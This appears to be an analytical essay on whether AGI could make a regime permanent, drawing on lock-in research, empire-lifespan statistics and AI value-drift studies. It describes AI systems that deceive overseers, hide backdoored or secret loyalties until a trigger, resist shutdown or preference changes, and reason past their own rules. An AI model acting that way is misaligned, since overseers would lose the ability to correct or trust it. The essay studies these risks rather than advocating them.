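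This resembles Deudney's launch codes, because it makes stopping easier than starting. Like MAIM, it needs rivals to be visible, but putting the computers in known places makes that easier. The advocates' model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four other countries under a common authority. The French government proposed it in May 1950, five years after the war, and the treaty was ready within a year. But its members had American protection against the Soviet Union, and no outside power could give the United States and China a similar guarantee.

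A veto can also be too easy to use. In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single member of parliament could block all legislation, and neighbouring powers bribed members to do it. The state became too weak to defend itself, and its neighbours eventually divided it between them. A 30% threshold is much safer, though a minority could still demand favours in return for letting the work continue.

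The vetoes would protect members only while members could still enforce them. An organisation with far better AI than any of its members might find ways to deceive them or keep its machines running against their wishes, so the proposal limits what the organisation may do with its own systems. If those safeguards failed, the final check would be force. A nuclear power could credibly threaten to use it against a captured organisation, but most countries could not and would have to rely on the few that could.

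## Could advanced AI make a regime permanent?

A captured world authority would be much less frightening if it were certain to fall within a century or two. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI could remove that certainty. Its main claim, which is about technical feasibility, has three parts. Founders could preserve a detailed record of their values for as long as they liked. They could build an institution, staffed by AI, that competently pursued those values until something outside stopped it. And if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution together and let it defend itself, it could last for millions of years, or perhaps trillions.

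### Storing values without loss

Founders have always had trouble telling later generations what they meant. Writing helped, but as Finnveden and colleagues point out, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that a new technology has created. A regime with advanced AI could store a mind that answers such questions. This mind might be a whole-brain emulation (a working digital copy of a particular person's brain) or an AGI that had spent a long time questioning the founders about difficult cases. Whenever a dispute arose, officials could start a fresh copy and ask for a ruling.

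The stored mind would have to survive small hardware errors, and the standard remedy is to store extra copies of the data. Suppose each bit in a computer's memory has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. Over a billion years, a bit would have only a 0.4% chance of never flipping. But if the computer keeps five copies of every bit and resets all five to the majority value each day, an error can last only if at least three copies flip on the same day. A petabyte of data, or 8 quadrillion bits, would then have about a 99.99% chance of lasting the billion years without an error.

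Backups protect against fires and earthquakes in the same way. If five sites each have a 0.1% chance of destruction on any day, and engineers rebuild a lost site within a day, the chance of ever losing all five at once in a billion years is about 0.04%. Keeping five copies at each site means storing 25 in total, a trivial expense for the minds of a few judges. The calculation assumes that accidents are independent, so it does not cover a war or a computer virus that hits every site together.

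This is the most secure part of the argument, but it only preserves the judge. Somebody still has to carry out the rulings.

### Staffing an institution with loyal AI

Human officials nearly always care about things like safety and status as well as their institution's goals, but an AGI might have only the institution's goals. Its designers could test it in thousands of simulated crises and perhaps read its thoughts directly.

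Nobody has solved the alignment problem, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that a regime's founders would need to solve only an easy version of it. They wouldn't have to control superintelligence, because AI about as capable as a human would be enough. A dominant institution could ban rival AI, which would let it use alignment methods far too slow and expensive for a company in a race. Its AI would also need to share the founders' values only approximately.

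Even a small risk at each handover of power adds up over many handovers. Suppose power passes to a new generation every 25 years, and each handover has a 5% chance of installing someone who abandons the founders' aims. Those aims would have about a 13% chance of surviving 1,000 years, or 40 handovers. If the founders instead handed power once to an AI that never had to hand it over again, their aims would have a better chance, 20%, even if that single handover had an 80% chance of failing.

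The AI would still have to learn about the world in order to act in it. In humans, values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so new experiences can change them. If AGI is similar, learning could slowly corrupt it. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest several precautions:

- **Resets.** AI systems with short tasks return to a well-tested state after each one.
- **Supervision.** Systems that need a long memory work under others that have seen less. The supervisors may not understand every decision, but they can block catastrophic ones.
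- **Fresh judges.** For important decisions, officials start up several copies of the original judge and give them the evidence in different orders. If the verdict depends on the order, something has gone wrong.
- **Votes.** Many copies with slightly different backgrounds decide independently, and the majority wins.

Voting among copies of an AI works very well against random drift. If each of 21 copies independently has a 10% chance of drifting, the chance that most of them drift is little more than one in a million. But if a single persuasive argument would mislead all of them, adding more copies doesn't help.

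If a persuasive argument kept unsettling the judges, the institution could censor it by training simple AI systems to recognise it and keep it away from everyone else. It could also stop all philosophy, or even all technological progress, so that no situation arose that the founders had not considered. A civilisation run this way would be miserable but stable. If AI systems can suffer, repeatedly resetting and interrogating them might also be a terrible wrong, though unscrupulous founders might not care.

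### Preventing disruption

For the third step, Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance and ask what could bring it down.

Ord estimates that natural disasters carry about a 1 in 10,000 risk of existential catastrophe per century. If the institution faced the same risk, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. But asteroids and giant volcanoes do most of their global damage by darkening the sky and ruining harvests, which AI systems running on nuclear power could survive, and pandemics would not affect those systems.

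Rebels would face an institution with far more loyal AI workers than there are people. At the extreme, it could assign one human-level AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting roughly enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year, which is far more than the average person produces. If the price of computing fell sixfold every decade, the slow end of the historical range, the cost would drop to about $2,400 a year within twenty years. AGI could also make the world much richer in the meantime, which would make the surveillance easier to afford.

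Finnveden and colleagues doubt that the institution would need to go so far. It would have to control powerful weapons and stop people from leaving to build a rival civilisation in space. It probably wouldn't need to control public opinion, since discontented citizens could do little against soldiers and police who stayed loyal. They are least sure about computer security, because a highly centralised world might be vulnerable to a single devastating hack. Aliens could also end the regime eventually, as Hanson argued.

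### The usual causes of collapse

Past regimes have been unstable for reasons that AGI might remove. Finnveden and his co-authors discuss four.

| Cause | Past example | What could change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | An American fleet's visit in 1853 led Japan, which had almost given up guns, to rearm | A world government would have no foreign rivals | The world might stay divided |
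| Ageing and death | Soviet and Chinese rule softened after Stalin and Mao died | AI systems would not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing | Immortal leaders might change their minds |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant group could adopt every invention first, and major inventions might eventually run out | A disruptive invention might come before anyone is dominant |
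| Internal rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | Loyal AI could replace the soldiers | The AI systems might all share a hidden flaw |

The first row depends more on politics than on AI. Other countries would still exist after AGI, so this part of the argument works only if one power or coalition already dominates the rest.

It is uncertain how much a regime's survival depends on its leader staying alive. Caplan thought succession was the main reason communist regimes changed, but Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Both could be right, since most dictators lose power in other ways, while the few who die in office may lead the regimes most likely to last. Immortality alone would therefore do little to keep an ordinary dictator in power, because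 he could still lose the army's support.

Advanced AI's effect on rebellion seems the most important, because rulers would no longer need people who could refuse orders. Stead and Hobbs fear losing this restraint on rulers.

### How confident the authors are

Finnveden and colleagues regard the arguments about storage and disruption as solid. They are less certain about aligning the AI and keeping it aligned. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but they admit they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

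They are especially confident that a regime could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could survive even if it stagnated. Lasting for trillions of years would require space travel, and therefore some technological progress. Leaving aliens aside, they think a trillion-year regime is more likely than not to be possible, and that the arguments fairly robustly support at least a 20% chance that it is. These are probabilities that somebody *could* build such a regime, not that somebody will.

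They also don't claim that the future depends heavily on what people do now, since perhaps hardly anyone would create an institution they could not later change. Nor do they claim that lock-in would take great effort. Values might settle on their own once people stopped ageing, major inventions ran out, and AI served every set of values equally well.

### From ten years to forever

MacAskill thinks some kind of lasting lock-in is fairly likely, perhaps soon. He expects the variance in the future's value (roughly, how far apart the best and worst possible outcomes are) to shrink by about a third this century, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid burst of progress driven by AI, will begin within ten years.

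Some of the mechanisms MacAskill describes don't require an AGI-run constitution. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler could instead design new citizens, AI or biological, to approve of the regime. MacAskill notes that such a dictatorship would need no surveillance, because the ruler would know that nobody would ever rebel, and that it might not look oppressive to a visitor.

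People might also fix their own values. A religious zealot could choose to be certain of a doctrine forever and never to want that certainty removed. Rivals who could adapt to new circumstances might outcompete such rigid people, but that would protect only a world that still had competition.

Space settlement could make a *division* of power permanent. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever arrives first could keep them indefinitely. People who want to keep power divided would then have to worry about how it was first divided.

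A regime could become permanent without planning to from the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government secures its position for ten years and uses the time to develop ways of securing it for another twenty. It uses those twenty to secure another forty, and so on. Finnveden and colleagues make a similar point, adding that the rulers would not have to decide at the outset what they wanted to preserve. There might be no identifiable moment when lock-in happened.

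### What a falling hazard rate does

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a surviving regime will end. Whether that rate keeps falling matters a great deal, as a simple example shows.

Suppose a regime has a constant hazard rate of 0.5% a year. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.995<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 0.7%. Now suppose the rate starts at 0.5% but falls by 1% of its value each year, to 0.495% in the second year and about 0.490% in the third. Even over an infinite future, the yearly rates add up to only 0.5 (0.005 divided by 0.01), so the chance of lasting indefinitely is *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 61%.

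A regime's chance of lasting indefinitely depends heavily on how fast the rate falls. If it falls by 0.5% a year, the total hazard is 1 and the chance is 37%. If it falls by only 0.1% a year, the total is 5 and the chance is back to 0.7%. A regime therefore needs to become more secure quickly, but it doesn't need to be nearly invulnerable at the start.

The failure rate also has to keep falling. Suppose that it falls by 1% a year, as before, but never below 0.01% because of some danger that nobody can remove. The chance of lasting 10,000 years is then about 23%, and the chance of lasting a million is practically zero. This is why Finnveden and colleagues spend so long on rare sources of failure that no ordinary government would worry about.

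By the same arithmetic, escape velocity may not make a regime permanent. Suppose a regime has a 5% chance of falling in its first ten years, another 5% in the next twenty, another 5% in the next forty, and so on. It has a 42% chance of lasting more than a million years and about a 15% chance of lasting a trillion, but it will fall eventually. To last indefinitely, it would also have to reduce the risk in each successive period. Still, the difference between a million years and for ever would hardly matter to the people living under it.

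### Do AI models keep the values they learn?

Present-day AI models can't settle how a future AGI would behave, but they do provide some evidence on whether learning systems keep their values.

Some training has lasting effects. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion at many points during training. The models picked up most of their opinions early, when they learned to imitate sample answers. Later training on people's preferences between answers usually changed those opinions little, mainly because both answers tended to express similar values. When the answers expressed clearly different values, the same kind of training could change the models' opinions. *Open Character Training* (2025) found that character instilled by training generally held up better against hostile prompts than character set by instructions.

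An AI's earlier values hold up less well when later training rewards conflict with them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small OpenAI model to follow a constitution that included a rule against helping anyone do serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps of this training, the model gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a version that had never learned the constitution. After 120 steps, the two versions gave harmful answers at about the same rate.

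Before 92% of its harmful answers, the model reasoned that its rules did not apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The version without the constitution did this only 34% of the time. The model had not simply forgotten its rules, and reminding it of its constitution did not bring its refusals back. This is worrying for founders who want an AI to interpret their constitution for ever, because the AI's interpretation could drift even if the text never changed. Consulting a fresh copy of the original judge would be a sensible defence.

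A regime would presumably try not to reward its AI for breaking the constitution, but might do so by accident. The wider evidence is mixed. Khursheed and colleagues mention one study in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly during later training for capability, and another in which a small amount of conflicting data erased the effects of earlier alignment training. Even their own model kept some of what it had learned, and still cheated less than the original on tasks unlike those that had taught it to cheat.

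### Would resets and tests work?

AI systems can also drift without any retraining. In Han, Xiong and colleagues' *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), models that had learned to use a coding tool for difficult maths problems worked through easy problems that didn't need it. After five rounds, one model's use of the tool on difficult problems had fallen from 59% to 29%, and another's from 57% to 17%. This was arguably more a bad habit than a change of values, but in a separate game, models trained not to collude colluded more often when they saw others profit from it.

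The models' parameters never changed in these experiments. The bad lessons were in a record of past results that the models read before each decision, so deleting the record would have removed the lessons. This supports Finnveden and colleagues' confidence in resets. But an AI that manages an economy or investigates a conspiracy needs a record of what has happened, and that record could mislead its replacement too.

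Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They told AI agents to maximise profits in a simulated stock market while messages urged them to put the environment first. Almost all the newer models stuck to the goal. But when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and some seemed to recognise the right goal but failed to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. So a model can resist drift, but replacing a compromised AI with a fresh copy offers less protection if the copy has to rely on its predecessor's files.

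*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) presents an evolutionary model in which agents with more experience are harder to turn away from what they have learned. A regime that constantly reset its AI would erase bad lessons, but it would also lose the stability that comes from experience.

Tests of loyalty can also fail. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. One model could reason before it answered, and its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, although readings of its internal activity showed a steady shift. When Kaplan turned the reasoning off, the shift appeared in the answers too. A government that relied on interviews could have judged this model loyal and missed the change that was visible in its internal activity.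 This supports Finnveden and colleagues' emphasis on tools for reading an AI's thoughts.

Designers may also be able to make AI protect its own values. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained models on short dialogues about what the word "I" referred to, such as the model's parameters, preferences or goals. The dialogues expressed no wish to survive, but models that identified with their preferences became 24 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to replace those preferences. For models that identified with their goals, the corresponding rise was only 8 points, but they agreed to let an identical copy replace them 95% of the time, compared with 47% for models without the training.

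An AI that accepts being reset but objects to a change of purpose is close to the perfect official for a permanent regime. It would also be dangerous for founders who had made a mistake. Hao and Ho found that such models tended to build a successor as a continuation of themselves, so an error in the original goal could pass from one generation of AI to the next.

### Would alignment be good enough?

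The experiments mostly involve small or fairly old models, and often deliberate attempts to corrupt them. A dominant institution could spend decades trying to make values stable, with much better tools. The results are therefore evidence that digital minds don't automatically have stable values, but only weak evidence that nobody could ever build ones that do.

An AI's loyalty would probably be hardest to ensure during an upgrade. Finnveden and colleagues argue that testers can usually detect disloyalty if they are at least as capable as the AI they are testing. That condition holds if the institution never improves its AI. If it does, each upgrade is a kind of succession in which the old AI has to judge a more capable one. They suggest making each improvement small and using many testers for each new system. A disloyal AI might still behave well until it saw a signal that the testers could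 not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number.

An institution could avoid this danger by freezing its technology, but only if it had no rivals. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with an evolutionary model. People can favour aligned AI while they are in control, but after that, alignment lasts only if it continues to help AI systems multiply. A world ruler could choose which systems to copy, but competition might force a ruler with rivals to copy whichever systems won.

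Finnveden and his co-authors argue that a failure of alignment would not bring back ordinary politics, because misaligned AI would probably end up ruling the world. That is plausible if the AI is very capable and its failures are serious. But they don't explore a middle possibility, in which AI serves a regime well enough to crush a rebellion next year but not reliably enough to preserve the regime's aims for 10,000 years. Such a regime could be brutal and long-lived without being permanent.

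### Karnofsky's doubts

Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in. In a 2021 Cold Takes post, he called lock-in one of the weakest points in that argument and his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing detail, so this weakness is less serious now.

His more important doubt is about competition. He thinks technology could remove ageing, the turnover of generations, natural disasters and the general disorder that limits what governments can control, but that it has no obvious tendency to stop societies from attacking one another. He suggests three ways attacks might stop anyway. The first country to develop advanced AI might gain a lead equivalent to several centuries. The great powers might divide up the galaxy and commit to leaving one another alone. Or settlements in space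 might be too hard to attack.

The future might not be open even if competition continues. Karnofsky describes a world where the most aggressive and hard-working digital beings take over most of the galaxy, whatever anyone wanted. This resembles Bostrom's fear of competition without values. Karnofsky contrasts it with deliberate lock-in and with "true dynamism", in which important things remain unpredictable. He thinks people might have to protect true dynamism with rules that require some diversity, and someone would have to enforce those rules.

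He also sees a bias towards lock-in over time, because an open society could close in any year, but a closed one may never reopen. If an open society had a 0.1% chance of closing each year, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years. But a society could stay open indefinitely if the risk fell fast enough. If the yearly chance started at 0.1% and fell by 1% of its value each year, the society would have about a 90% chance of never closing. Finnveden and colleagues observe that a society that had made lock-in permanently unlikely would already have stabilised something about itself.

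### Would reflection lead regimes to similar values?

Which regime wins might matter less if every regime would eventually reach the same conclusions. Finnveden and colleagues consider two ways this could happen. There might be moral truths that any careful thinker would discover, or regimes might accept Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds, a theory on which agents who reason alike have grounds to compromise with one another even if they never meet. Institutions that were ambitious about philosophy might then start with very different values and end up behaving in much the same way. If so, AGI could not stabilise many different sets of values in such institutions.

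Advanced AI could still stabilise the founders' values in an institution that refused to reflect on them. The methods that keep an AI judge from drifting also keep it from learning that the founders were wrong. If the judge changes its mind after hearing a new argument, it may be very hard to tell whether the argument corrupted it or taught it something. A frightened ruler could ban such arguments to avoid having to decide.

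MacAskill gives reasons to expect a dictator to do this. Moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to justify themselves to critics, and a world dictator would never have to listen to critics. He also thinks that people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would refuse to do philosophy, but those that refused would probably include many of the worst. So even if thoughtful regimes tended to agree, that would give little protection against permanent tyranny.

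## What history and present-day AI show about lasting rule

Nobody has ever run a state with AI officials, so there is no direct historical test of the claim that such a state could last for millions of years. But there are good records of how long ordinary states lasted and how their rulers lost power. The main question to ask of these records is whether the hazard rate falls with age.

### Do states become safer with age?

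In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman examined 41 ancient empires. They lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, though Elam, in what is now Iran, lasted about 1,000 years and one Central Asian empire only about 30. The lifespans roughly followed an exponential distribution, in which an empire's risk of falling does not depend on its age. A mean of 220 years implies a risk of about 0.45% a year and about a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

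Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found a different pattern in hundreds of premodern states, whose risk of collapse rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest that states may wear out through environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality or rulers who take too much. This differs from human ageing, in which the risk of dying doubles every six or seven years with no such levelling off, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

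So the disagreement is about young states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state's yearly risk of ending starts at 0.1%, rises steadily to 0.6% over 200 years and then stays there. The state has about a 50% chance of lasting 200 years, compared with 40% at Arbesman's constant rate. But its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.4%, compared with 1.1%. Under either pattern, a state has practically no chance of lasting even 10,000 years.

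Arbesman's data may have missed the lower risk that young empires faced, because the table that Discover reprints dates each empire from its "adulthood" and so probably leaves out some of the early years that Scheffer and colleagues found safest. This can't be the whole explanation, because Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, used start and end dates for 168 empires and also found a roughly constant risk. Their mean lifespan was 298 years, which implies a hazard rate of about 0.34% a year. The median was 210 years, very close to the 207 that an exponential distribution predicts. Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, found a similar rate of 0.35% for 87 agrarian civilisations.

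Scheffer and colleagues have the larger sample. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), their sample contained 324 states, and a second database of 291 societies gave the same result. Their study is probably the better guide to young states, but all these figures depend on rough dates. Elam, for example, lasts about 1,000 years in Arbesman's data and about 2,000 in Ciliberti's. Arbesman also counts Rome and Byzantium as two empires rather than one, as Ciliberti does.

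What counts as an end is also unclear. In the database that Kemp (2024) describes in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, an end may be a complete collapse, a coup or a change of dynasty, and even Rome's change from republic to empire would qualify. These are very different events for someone worried about lock-in. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow*, studied the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE and found that they ended at a constant rate of nearly 7% a year, a half-life of ten years. Yet the office of emperor lasted more than two thousand years, several times longer than any dynasty that held it. If MacAskill is right that lasting values matter more than lasting rulers, the lifespan studies may make history look more changeable than it was.

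Modern autocracies seem to be fairly short-lived. *Quantifying the `end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) estimates an average lifetime of 84 years for full autocracies and 337 for full democracies. These figures are projections from a model, and no modern democracy has yet lasted 337 years. The model assumes that a country's next change depends only on how democratic it is now, so it leaves out any advantage a regime gains by entrenching itself.

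### Would a state without rivals last longer?

Ciliberti attributes the constant risk of collapse partly to competition. An empire may learn how to survive as it ages, but its rivals keep learning too. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. If rivals are the main reason that experience doesn't make empires safer, a world government, which would have no rivals, could become less likely to collapse as it aged.

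A simulation of Old World states in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* suggests the opposite. About 30% of the simulated states collapsed from within, and their neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires had few rivals able to invade them, but they all collapsed anyway and did not last much longer than smaller states. Their populations grew until there were too few elite positions for everyone who expected one. New states that formed after such a crisis usually lasted about 200 years before the next crisis.

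These collapses are closer to Kant's prediction that a universal despotism would end in anarchy than to Caplan's fear that it might last. But they follow from the modeller's assumptions about farming societies. A regime with advanced AI could easily fill its offices with AI officials that did not compete for promotion, though it might still face a frustrated human elite.

Being large does not guarantee that a regime will last. Ciliberti found that empires lasting less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they suddenly fell.

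### How autocrats lose power

Rulers usually fall much sooner than states do. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik classified 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds were removed by people inside their own government, army or security forces.

| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share | Who usually had to act |
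|---|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% | Officers, ministers or guards who turned on the leader |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% | Crowds, and often soldiers or police who would not shoot them |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% | Crowds, and officials who preferred concessions to repression |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% | A killer, sometimes with help from inside |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% | A foreign government and its army |

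A coup always needs some of the ruler's own staff to disobey, and an uprising usually does too. In August 2024 the Bangladeshi army would not fire on crowds to enforce a curfew, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled after fifteen years in power. In October 2025 an elite army unit in Madagascar joined young protesters, and the president fled as well. Soldiers' disobedience decided both cases, and loyal AI soldiers and police would not have disobeyed. Foreign intervention, the rarest way for rulers to lose power, is the only one that doesn't need anyone inside the country to disobey.

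Old age matters much less. In *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Sandberg described using databases of political leaders to measure how age affects the chance of losing power, then modelling a world in which leaders did not age. The average dictator's time in power rose from about 12 years to about 16. If the risk of losing power were constant, this would mean that ageing accounts for only a quarter of it. Caplan, by contrast, had said on the same podcast that an unageing Stalin would have an 80% chance of still ruling Russia.

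Sandberg's and Svolik's figures together give a rough idea of how much loyal AI could prolong a dictator's rule. Suppose a ruler does not age, lasts 16 years on average and faces Svolik's five dangers in the proportions above. Without coups, the average would rise to about 50 years. If foreign intervention were the only danger left, it would be about 300 years. This estimate is crude, since plotters who could not stage a coup might try something else, but it suggests that replacing human staff with loyal AI would keep a dictator in power far longer than curing old age would.

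Sandberg also found that the risk is high early in a dictator's career, falls as the ruler gets rid of competitors, and slowly rises again later, partly because of age. This is some evidence that rulers can entrench themselves, at least for a while. Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Possible reasons include better methods of holding on to power and better medicine.

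A regime often survives its ruler's fall. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz tracked 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010, treating a regime as the group that chooses leaders and policies. When a leader lost power, someone else from the same group often took over, so Svolik's figures overstate how often regimes end. When the group itself lost power, another autocracy replaced it about half the time. Neither dataset supports the hope that a tyranny's collapse usually brings freedom.

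### Surveillance and protest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and three fellow economists studied AI and political control in China in the 2010s. They combined records of government contracts with data on local unrest and found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. To test whether the technology worked, they used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that favoured protest brought out fewer people in places that had bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. The companies that won the contracts also went on to develop more software, including commercial products, so repression and innovation supported each other.

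This is good evidence that the technology suppressed local protest, but not that it kept the regime in power, because the regime was not close to falling. In November 2022, people in several heavily monitored Chinese cities protested against the Covid lockdowns, and the government abandoned most of its restrictions within weeks. Cameras may have helped the police find the protesters afterwards, but they did not prevent the protests or the policy reversal.

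More recent evidence is also mixed. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* recorded a fifteenth consecutive year of decline in internet freedom worldwide, but the country that improved most was Bangladesh, where Hasina's government had fallen despite shutting down the internet for days. Digital repression can make protest harder to organise, but it does not ensure that soldiers will fire on protesters.

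By Svolik's count, crowds are a smaller danger to dictators than insiders are, so a dictator has more to gain from watching generals and ministers than from watching crowds. AI that can read all the insiders' messages might do this much better than a secret police force, which could itself join a plot. Studies of street protest can't measure how much this would help a dictator.

### Beliefs that settle without a ruler

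Values could also become entrenched without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) investigates a feedback loop between language models and their users. A model learns opinions from people and repeats them, people become more confident because the model seems to agree, and the next model learns from those more confident people.

In their mathematical model, one AI and a group of people all try to estimate the same quantity, and everyone keeps making new, honest measurements. The AI gives each person's estimate a weight λ<sub>1</sub>, and each person gives the AI's estimate a weight λ<sub>2</sub>, where a weight of 1 means it counts as much as one's own. People mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate is partly based on theirs, so they count the same evidence again and again.

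With *N* − 1 people, the outcome depends on (*N* − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>. If this is no more than 1, the repeated evidence fades and the group finds the truth. If it is above 1, the old evidence grows exponentially while new measurements add up only steadily, so the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 people, weights of 0.09 give a safe 0.81, but weights of 0.11 give 1.21. The threshold seems alarmingly easy to cross, though Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each opinion less as a group grows. Users who realised that the AI was echoing them could also discount what it told them.

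They next ran a simulation in which a small OpenAI model played both 100 people and the authority those people consulted. Over 200 rounds on each of four political questions, the simulated people converged on views near one extreme or the other. But they received no new evidence and were all copies of the same model, so they probably converged more easily than real people would.

For the third test, the researchers examined a year of messages from real conversations on a public chatbot site with about 167,000 users. They picked out the ideas related to morality, politics or religion and measured how varied those ideas were. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, which is what the hypothesis predicts if each version has learned from more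 recent users. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not sure why the drops occurred. A new version might attract different uses. What people type into a chatbot is also a poor measure of what they believe, and a year is far too short to tell whether a change is permanent. The study makes a feedback loop plausible, but it is very weak evidence that today's AI is locking in anyone's values. Dividing power between governments would not remove the danger the study identifies if people in rival countries all relied on the same few models.

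### How far the evidence reaches

The 168 empires Ciliberti studied ruled for a total of about 50,000 years. None of them controlled the whole world or could govern without human staff. Their record is strong evidence that age gives ordinary regimes no lasting protection from collapse. It is much weaker evidence about a regime with no outside rivals and no mortal staff, because such a regime would have removed the causes of most of the recorded falls.

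Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that a world regime would face Arbesman's hazard rate and a 10% chance that AI would make it practically immortal. The regime then has an 11% chance of lasting 1,000 years, about ten times the historical figure, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that AI makes it practically immortal. Evidence about whether AI systems can stay loyal could therefore change the estimate a great deal, while more data on ancient empires would hardly affect it.

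The regime's early years would not show whether it was permanent either. Even with a 1% chance of falling each year, it would have a 37% chance of surviving its first century, so a hundred years of stability would be only modest evidence of permanence. People might have to live under the regime while they waited for better evidence.

Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for measuring a regime's risk of falling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If regimes fall because of upheaval rather than the passage of time, a regime might face a century's worth of risk in that decade, which at Harper's rate is about a 30% chance of falling. A regime that survived would have gained a century's worth of new ways to stay in power.

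## How one group could come to rule the world, and how likely it is

A group would have to gain control of the world before it could make its rule permanent, and no group is close to that today. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. AI might change this by letting a few people take control of a powerful state or AI project, which could then gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. In November, *Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026) described the main routes and estimated how likely each one is.

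### Taking over a democracy from within

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could make them possible there, even for one person acting alone. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey nobody else. The leaders of an AI project could build systems that pass every security test but secretly serve them, and that could pass this loyalty on to the next generation of systems. Or a few insiders could keep the best AI for themselves and use its superhuman skill at strategy, persuasion and weapons design to gain enough power to stage a coup.

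A head of government and an AI company would be dangerous together because each has what the other lacks. Governments have legal authority and armies, but *AI Emerges as New Factor in Western Alliance Strategy* (IANS, 2026) quotes Emanuele Rossi as observing that governments depend on technology they often neither develop nor own. Torges considers this partnership one of the two most likely routes to control of the future. Courts, elections, rival companies and the partners' own staff are all obstacles, though staff would matter less as AI took over their jobs.

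A company acting alone would need far fewer people than large projects did in the past. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and any of them might have talked or walked out. But the government of the company's home country would probably notice the company's growing power and could step in in time. For this reason, Torges gives a combined chance of about 8% to all the routes that involve only a company leader.

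Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share their best systems with several outside parties and to check those systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. Whether more suppliers would help depends on whether the honest systems could stop a disloyal one. Suppose a government has three suppliers and each has a 5% chance of hiding a loyalty in its AI. The chance that at least two have done so is under 1%, so three suppliers would be safer than one if two honest systems could stop a disloyal one. But the chance that at least one has done so is about 14%, so three would be riskier than one if a single disloyal system were enough for a coup.

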